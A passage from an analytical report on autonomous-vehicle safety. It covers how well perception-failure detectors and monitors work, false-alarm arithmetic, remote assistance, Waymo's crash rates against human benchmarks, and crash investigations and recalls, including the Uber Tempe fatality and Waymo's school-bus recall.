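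The detector also got worse at separating correct pixels from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from about 0.88 on the Cityscapes validation images to between 0.61 and 0.73 on the American ones. The detector uses the same network's scores, so a change that makes the network less accurate can also make the detector less accurate. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk because the detector was discarding correct pixels.

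Part of the drop comes from differences between the data sets. Some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely. But the test conditions were also favorable, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image separately, which a moving car cannot do. They stress that discarding a prediction doesn't remove the danger, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution.

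### Stronger detectors and what they detect

Features from vision foundation models have made unfamiliar images much easier to recognise. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) modelled how common each combination of features was in Cityscapes and flagged images with uncommon combinations. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that their best detector and three older methods each missed when flagging 5% of familiar images.

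| Method | Basis of the flag | Missed, real obstacles on streets | Missed, dense artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Strength of the raw outputs | 97% | 99% |
| Entropy | How evenly confidence is spread | 88% | 90% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training images | 78% | 88% |
| Keser and colleagues | Density of foundation-model features | 16% | 0% |

Broad training explains much of the improvement. When Keser and colleagues trained a network of the same design only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it missed 44% of the obstacle images instead of 16%. The best detector's results also depended on the weather. It missed 36% of images with light artificial fog, but 8% of those taken in real fog and 4% in snow. It flagged every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed about a third of those taken in real rain, which show wet surroundings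 without drops on the lens.

The same detector flagged every image from an Indian data set. This could warn a company that its network has not been trained for Indian roads, but in a car driving there the alarm would be constant, so it wouldn't show when to brake. When Keser and colleagues kept only the quarter of the Indian images that the detector ranked as most familiar, one network's overlap score rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Most of the network's errors therefore had little to do with how unfamiliar the image was.

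Detecting the errors directly is harder. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed a road user within 50 metres ahead of the car, in a corridor 11 metres wide. The monitor uses statistics of the lidar detector's internal activity over four frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed road user, it had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Even when it caught only 50%, it flagged 24% of the frames without a miss. The lidar detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with a miss, probably because misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where at least one object usually gets a high score.

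Vision-language models give mixed results. In Runwal and colleagues' video test, the model detected 51 of 66 hazardous stretches but also flagged 84 of 180 normal ones. A more heavily compressed version, which would need less memory in a car, detected only seven hazards. Members of the same group (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*) later asked the model what the car should do next and compared the answer with what the car did. This method detected 77% of wrong actions with 12% false alarms, while a model that judged the whole video in one step detected 54% with 7% false alarms. The 235 clips were generated video, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

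### Whether a failure endangers the planned path

A car can safely carry on after some perception failures, such as overlooking a parked van on a side street. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) note that perception failures are too frequent for a car to make a safety manoeuvre after each one. Their method estimates how much more dangerous a failure makes the car's planned path.

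Suppose the radar reports an object that the camera missed, and the car has ignored the radar. Once a monitor notices the disagreement, the method builds an alternative scene that includes the object. Prediction software then generates 1,000 possible futures for the scene as the car perceived it and 1,000 for the alternative. Each future gets a danger score, based for example on how close the vehicles come. Let A be the score in the perceived scene and B the score in the alternative. The method sets a threshold θ that A stays below with probability p, such as 95%, and estimates

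R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the chance that the alternative scene is dangerous when the perceived one seems safe.

The difficulty is that A and B depend on each other, since most of the scene is the same, but the software can only sample them separately. A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. If v is the chance that B stays below θ, then

R = 1 − C(p, v) / p

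where C is the copula. Nobody knows C here, but no copula can exceed the smaller of its two inputs, so R is at least 1 − v/p whenever v is below p. If, as an illustration, only 4% of the alternative futures stay below θ and p is 95%, R is at least 96%. The method also allows for sampling error, and raises an alarm if the lower limit is still above 90%.

Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios, of which 24 ended in a collision. The best version warned of 22 of the 24 collisions, on average 4.7 seconds before impact, and gave five false alarms in the other 76 scenarios. A simpler method based on collision probability detected about as many collisions, but only 26 to 28% of its alarms were correct, compared with 81% for the best version.

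The researchers assumed that another monitor had already found each failure, and they made the alternative scenes by adding small errors to the true ones. If every sensor misses a person lying in the road, there is no disagreement from which to build an alternative scene. The method can therefore reduce false alarms from known failures but can't reveal an object that the whole system has missed.

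### False alarms when unfamiliar frames are rare

Most of these tests contain far more unfamiliar or dangerous scenes than a road does. If a share p of frames is unfamiliar, and a detector flags a share D of those and a share F of the familiar ones, the share of flags that are right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events in general.

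Suppose, with invented numbers, that one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. Only about one in 5,300 of its flags would be correct. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the detector would raise about 1,800 false flags an hour and one correct flag about every three hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.001%.

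Tests can overstate how often a detector's flags will be right in use if what it flags is more common in the test. Runwal and colleagues set a goal that at least 80% of flags should be right, and report that their system reached 82.8%. That figure comes from a test on still images, 79% of which showed road damage, so a system that flagged every image would have scored 79%. If only one image in 1,000 showed damage, about 0.1% of their system's flags would be right. Similarly, if one perception failure in 1,000 led to a collision, instead of 24 in 100, only about 1.4% of the alarms from Antonante and colleagues' method would be right.

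False alarms are also a problem for detectors that flag anomalies in surveillance video. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports that detectors set to catch 90% of anomalous frames raised a median of about 32,000 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or almost nine for every ten frames.

Very low false-alarm rates are possible when the signal is distinctive. *VZCrash* (2026) describes a test of software that recognises crashes from a vehicle's motion sensors. In two days, about 123,000 vehicles recorded 735,000 episodes of harsh driving, of which people confirmed 143 as crashes. A simple physical rule gave false alarms in only 780 episodes, or 0.1% of the total, but crashes were so rare that 88% of its alarms were wrong. A model trained on the full data set gave ten false alarms, and 91.5% of its alarms were right. Unfamiliar objects may be harder to detect, because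 they can look much like familiar ones, whereas a crash produces a violent jolt.

False flags matter much less when engineers use a detector to choose recordings for labelling, because no vehicle brakes in response to them. In the illustration, flagged frames are 19 times as likely to be unfamiliar as randomly chosen ones. Hodge and colleagues also describe using such detectors to notice gradual changes in the data and to decide when to retrain the network and revise the safety case.

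### Pooling flags over time

A car can wait until five frames in a row are flagged before it reacts. If false flags in different frames were independent, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag five in a row only about once in 90 hours, compared with 1,800 single frames an hour. Waiting for five frames delays the reaction by half a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres. It also lowers the detection rate. With independent errors, a detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar frames would flag all five only 77% of the time.

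Real false flags are often not independent from frame to frame, because a reflection that triggers one usually stays in view. Pooling frames works well when the detector's score only flickers around the threshold. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to imitate a vision-language model's judgement of situations such as a stopped school bus. They used one threshold to turn a flag on and another to turn it off. In 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, this cut false alarms from 8.3% of frames to 1%. Yatbaz and colleagues used four frames instead of one, but this lowered their false alarms only from 82% to 76% at the same detection rate, which suggests that most of them persisted from frame to frame.

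Counting separate events better reflects what a passenger would experience. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored four end-to-end planners on real recordings to detect plans that would bring the car within a metre of another road user. Their best monitor missed about half of these events when it raised one false alarm every two minutes, and detected 71 to 84% of them when it raised one every 30 seconds.

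Xiong and colleagues point out that they can't measure a more useful rate, such as one false alarm an hour, with only 50 minutes of test driving. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below one an hour would take at least three hours without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 hours would take at least 3,000 hours. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) gave two false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, after an earlier version gave nine. Two false alarms in such a short test are consistent with any true rate from about 2 to 74 an hour.

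### Limiting flags to the vehicle's path

Many false flags mark things a car will never hit. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, found that existing detectors often flag sky and vegetation, and used a vision-language model to suppress these flags. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits flags to the road area. The best detector listed in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) flags 2.1% of ordinary pixels when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones on RoadAnomaly, a set of only 60 images. If most of those wrongly flagged pixels lie outside the road area, limiting flags to that area would remove them.

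If, for example, one false flag in 50 concerns something in the car's path, the 1,800 an hour become 36, which is still far too many for hard braking. Restricting flags to the car's path also removes some useful ones, such as one for a child in an unusual costume who is about to run off the pavement. Using predicted movements, as Antonante and colleagues do, avoids part of this loss, but only if the prediction software can handle the unfamiliar object.

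Pooling and path limits work best together when the detector can locate the problem. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor is designed to flag only misses in the corridor ahead, but it uses statistics of the whole scene and can't locate the missed object. A car could respond to such a flag only with a general slowdown.

### The cost of unneeded braking

Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to a simulated car that braked to a stop after an alarm, and the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. Every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test could not show how often the car would stop unnecessarily on an ordinary road, or how those stops would affect traffic behind it.

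An unneeded stop can cause a crash if the following driver reacts late, and a car that stays stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle. Runwal and colleagues therefore treat an unneeded switch to the backup system as a hazard. They rate it B on the car industry's scale from A to D, and they rate an undetected hazard D, the most serious level. Cheng and colleagues add that frequent false alarms slow the car and lead human drivers to switch the system off.

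A rough calculation shows when braking at every flag makes the car safer. Suppose that one unfamiliar frame in 1,000 would lead to a crash if the car didn't brake, and that braking always prevents it. With the detector from the earlier illustration, only one flag in 5,300 marks an unfamiliar frame, so braking prevents one crash per 5.3 million flags. If unneeded braking causes a crash more often than once in 5.3 million times, the detector makes the car less safe.

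None of these experiments measured that crash risk. It probably depends on speed, the distance to the vehicle behind and how hard the car brakes. Easing off the accelerator is much safer than an emergency stop, so a car can do it on weaker evidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest braking more gently when the monitor is less certain, and Antonante and colleagues' method allows several alarm levels, each with a different response.

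### When a remote human can help

Remote assistance seems to avoid the problem, because a human can look at the scene and dismiss a false alarm. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not viable for general use without remote assistance, and that the safety of this assistance depends on four conditions.

An out-of-distribution detector could help the vehicle detect when it must request assistance, but the experiments show that it may leave many errors unflagged or produce many needless requests.

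The assistant also has to understand the situation, which may require looking at what happened before the request. Live video may not show whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit by the car, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

The assistant then needs enough time and control to solve the problem. A company may forbid its staff to move the car remotely. Even if an answer took only ten seconds, a car at 25 miles per hour would travel about 110 metres before receiving it, so the car usually has to slow down or stop first. A needless request can therefore make the car brake unnecessarily.

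Finally, the company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring. If a car can't tell whether a traffic light is red and the assistant wrongly says it is green, the car can't correct the error. In January 2026, a remote assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

Waymo stresses that its remote staff do not drive, and Koopman says that company heads present remote help as optional advice, like phoning a friend. Koopman rejects this description because the car's safety in unfamiliar situations depends on the answers. Even if remote staff never steer, a car may enter a junction because an assistant said the light was green. That answer is then part of the safety system, and a safety case needs an error rate for it.

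It also needs enough assistants. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes two minutes. On average, 33 assistants are busy. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars ask at once, a team of 50 would need 40 minutes to answer everyone. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including those from hurricanes and earthquakes that their fleets have not yet faced.

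## Crash records of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash record reflects how the whole car performs in real traffic. It includes crashes caused by missed objects, needless braking or wrong answers from remote assistance, but excludes errors that harmed nobody. Waymo has published the longest such record, which reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver in June 2026.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

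Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Average human drivers covering the same distance there would have had about 1,024 crashes with a reported injury. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
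| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that accounts for chance variation in the fleet's crashes but not for error in the human benchmark rate.

Results for injury crashes differ by type.

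| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

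Junction crashes account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fell least and make up 48% of the fleet's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected for human drivers.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The fleet's crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The data for human drivers come from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. These sources define a crash differently. Until June 2025, a robotaxi company had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while many human drivers don't tell the police about crashes that injure someone. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag.

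NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for this. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and it excludes freeways to match the types of road Waymo's cars use. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at those hours than people do.

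Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make it look twice as dangerous.

Two peer-reviewed papers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo publishes its data files so that others can repeat the calculation.

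### An independent count and insurance claims

In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled under-reporting differently. They read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, they removed about a quarter, for example because a human was driving or the car was not on a public road. They judged 22% of the remaining 736 to be reportable, including doubtful cases.

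Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the clearly reportable cases and only 16% of those judged unreportable. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it relies on the company's mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also co-written a checklist for such studies with several people who wrote Waymo's papers.

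The study gives some evidence about false alarms. If Waymo's cars often braked for nothing, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often, although the 13 cases are consistent with anything from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers.

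Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. These are liability claims, so they cover only harm for which someone sought payment from Waymo, not every crash its cars were in.

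Other companies must report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but they did not have the mileage data to calculate a comparable rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share of crashes also falls. In Waymo's data, for example, junction crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected for human drivers but 8% of the fleet's. The mix can show which crashes a fleet is relatively good at avoiding, but not how often it crashes, because a company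 with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

### How a different benchmark changes the percentage

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is about 1.3. Correcting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's figure by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland.

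The fleet's own rate also differs (0.67 and 0.31), partly because Teoh and colleagues excluded some minor injuries. The reductions, 90% and 76%, are therefore closer to each other than the benchmarks are. For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, including those without injuries, the reduction was only 35%.

The next table keeps Waymo's overall injury rate at 0.67 per million miles and changes only the benchmark. The last row uses an invented crash rate as an illustration.

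| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.1 | 68% |
| Careful drivers with half the average rate | 1.9 | 64% |

Leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, and counting crashes instead of vehicles would be a mistake. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers is reasonable, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other safety studies, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A benchmark of newer cars is available for insurance claims and makes little difference. Against it, Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims.

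The definition of a crash can matter even more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives rates from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles for different groups of human-driven ride-hail cars, supervised automated cars and driverless cars in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' rate for human drivers there is lower, at 2.4, because it includes only crashes in police records. Comparing a fleet's rate from one source with a human rate from the other could therefore make the fleet look many times better or worse than it is.

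In a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, Koopman warned that companies have an incentive to choose a favourable baseline, such as crashes that were mostly their fault or insurance claims that were paid. Waymo's main comparison includes every crash regardless of fault, so it avoids both. The percentage depends on the benchmark, but none of these alternatives comes close to reversing the result for injuries.

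### Deaths and other outcomes with few events

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average and a 33% chance of none. The record up to 2024 therefore provides almost no evidence about deaths.

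At the same human rate, 271 million miles would include about six fatal crashes. A fleet could easily have only three by chance, because one no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", and its three crashes in that category may or may not have been fatal. Its mileage is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires that there are no deaths and that the car does not change.

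Serious injuries are also too rare for firm conclusions about some individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where the benchmark predicts 1.9 serious crashes over the fleet's 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes over that distance. In Austin, the benchmark predicts 3.6, and the chance of none is 3%.

Crash counts for particular types of road user are also small. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, three reportable crashes involved cyclists, which gives a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo had nine injury crashes with cyclists when 65 would be expected, which is much stronger evidence of a reduction. But neither comparison separates children from adults, or people lying in the road from people crossing it, so the overall figures can't show whether the weaknesses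 found in perception experiments also affect robotaxis.

### What the average can hide

If one mile in 100,000 were in a flooded lane, Waymo's fleet would have driven 2,713 flooded miles. The totals in the table are real, but the flood figures are invented, with an injury crash every 100 flooded miles for the fleet and every 100,000 for human drivers.

| Condition | Fleet miles | Expected for human drivers | Fleet's injury crashes |
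|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes | 2,713 | 0.03 | 27 |
| All other driving | 271.3 million | 1,024 | 156 |
| Total | 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 |

In floods, the fleet crashes 1,000 times as often as human drivers, yet it has 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Anyone reading the individual reports would notice 27 crashes in floods. But if the fleet instead had one injury crash every 10,000 flooded miles, which is still ten times the human rate, the record would include an average of 0.27 such crashes and have a 76% chance of including none.

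Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet many challenging situations, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't handle them. The average crash rate includes every rare condition in proportion to how often the cars meet it, even hazards that nobody has listed. This is the right weighting if the aim is to reduce total harm. In the second version of the illustration, floods cause one injury crash per billion miles, while the fleet prevents about 3,100 over the same distance. Keeping the cars off the road until engineers solve the flooding problem would therefore lead to far more injuries. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that found earlier deployment could prevent more harm than later deployment.

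This is a strong argument for using the average to judge the fleet's past effect, but not for using it in places where exposure differs. In a city where one mile in 1,000 is flooded, the fleet in the table would have about ten injury crashes per million miles from floods alone. The human rate would still be about 3.8, so the fleet would go from having 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to having nearly three times as many.

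Koopman also objects to judging safety only by net harm, because risk can shift from one group to another or come from negligent driving. For example, a fleet could reduce total injuries by preventing hundreds among people in cars, while hitting more wheelchair users than human drivers do.

### New cities, freeways, snow and software

Koopman's list of threats to conclusions from fleet mileage starts with software updates, which may be weekly, and changes in the places and conditions where the cars drive. Each update or change could make past experience irrelevant.

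Waymo's results support some transfer of safety performance between cities. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, less than a factor of two, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three. Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to the analysis in June, had about seven injury crashes, compared with 56 expected from the human benchmark. This is good evidence that the fleet can drive well in another large southern city.

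The first miles in a new city provide much less evidence. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 560,000 miles in Austin and had two reportable crashes, a rate 3% above the human one. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. After 21 million miles, the injury crash rate there was 84% below the human benchmark. A regulator deciding about Austin in 2024 would have had to rely mainly on results from other cities.

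Those crash results may not apply to places very different from where the fleet has driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the evidence limited because the fleet drives only on mapped urban roads. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for Waymo's future locations or for other companies.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Almost half of the reduction on city streets comes from junction crashes, which matter little on freeways. Freeway speeds are also higher, so the car must detect stopped vehicles and debris from farther away. The 82% figure therefore can't be applied to freeways.

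The record provides no evidence about snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it. It does include rain, and two of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample happened on wet roads. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for wet roads without knowing how many miles the cars drove on them.

Waymo combines data from all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group. It reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes through December 2025 and the same reduction through June 2026. The reduction must therefore have been about the same over the roughly 100 million miles driven in between, despite any software updates.

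This stability is reassuring about updates in general, but one bad release could easily go unnoticed in the crash rate. At the end of 2025, the fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week. At its usual rate, it would average 2.7 injury crashes per 4 million miles. Suppose a new release doubles that rate and stays on the road for a week. If Waymo treated seven or more injury crashes in a week as a warning, chance alone would trigger the warning in about 2% of normal weeks, but the bad release would trigger it only 30% of the time. A release that made the cars miss only one kind of rare object would be even harder to detect, because it would hardly change the weekly count.

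## Crash investigations and safety recalls

One bad software release may hardly change a fleet's weekly crash count, and some dangerous behaviour never causes a crash. Reports on single incidents can reveal some of these problems because they describe what the sensors picked up, how the software interpreted it and what the car did next.

In the United States, most of these reports come through two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them. NHTSA can order a safety recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update that the company installs on its own cars. The company writes the recall report, so the report normally gives the company's own explanation of the fault.

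### Early crashes with things the car had detected

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres.

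The software labelled Herzberg as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between labels several times. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it treated her as a new object with no past movement and often predicted that she would stay still. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent hard braking on false alarms, which used up nearly all the remaining time. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

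Unfamiliarity was part of the cause. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and software can easily mislabel a person with a bicycle. But discarding an object's history when its label changed was an ordinary design fault that could have affected any object with an unstable label. The safety driver was also watching a show on a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause.

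In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 miles per hour. The car had detected the bus and recognised that it could bend in the middle. When the rear half blocked the car's view of the front half, the software kept predicting the rear's movement from where it expected the front to go. The rear was visibly braking, but the car responded too late. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles to correct the prediction error.

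That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report on its recall of 950 vehicles says that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic is a sensible response. Engineers hired by Cruise found that one camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track them.

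Cruise estimated that, without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. The fleet had completed only about five million driverless miles, so the estimate must depend heavily on assumptions about how often such circumstances arise.

Waymo's early recalls concern less serious crashes. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software predicted the pickup's path wrongly because it wasn't moving in the direction it faced. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", a measure of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map had no hard edge between the alley and the pole.

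A third recall, in May 2025, addressed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, which Waymo's cars had hit 16 times at low speed since 2022. Thin or hanging objects return few laser points, so the cars may have failed to detect them. NHTSA had earlier noted that Waymo's cars had hit some clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, after four crashes in which it was in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can request a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned that the software may fail to detect that the cameras' view has deteriorated, or may warn the driver too late.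 Low sun is common, so these crashes can be explained without a rare object.

### How a prediction update sent cars past school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened its inquiry in October because of a media report. It judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

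Waymo later explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already followed a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the road while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

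In these cases the car had detected the bus and was stopping or had stopped, so the perception system had worked correctly. The old rule produced this behaviour only after the new predictions activated it. A developer who tested the rule and the prediction software separately might have found nothing wrong with either. School buses are also common, so this fault had little to do with unfamiliar objects.

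In October, a Waymo spokesperson said the company had already made improvements and would add more in its next release, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while studying a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and on 10 December reported a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, but to no collisions.

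The fleet's crash record therefore does not show this fault. Waymo said that its cars' pedestrian detection kept working while they passed the buses. This may have lowered the risk, but a child can step out from in front of a bus too late for any car to stop.

### Violations after the November fix

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses that record passing vehicles. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations by Waymo's cars from the start of the school year to 20 November 2025, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

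Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. A missing update can't explain the later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports a 20th citation by 1 December and Waymo's refusal of the district's request to stop driving during the hours when students ride the buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a total of 24 violations by mid-January.

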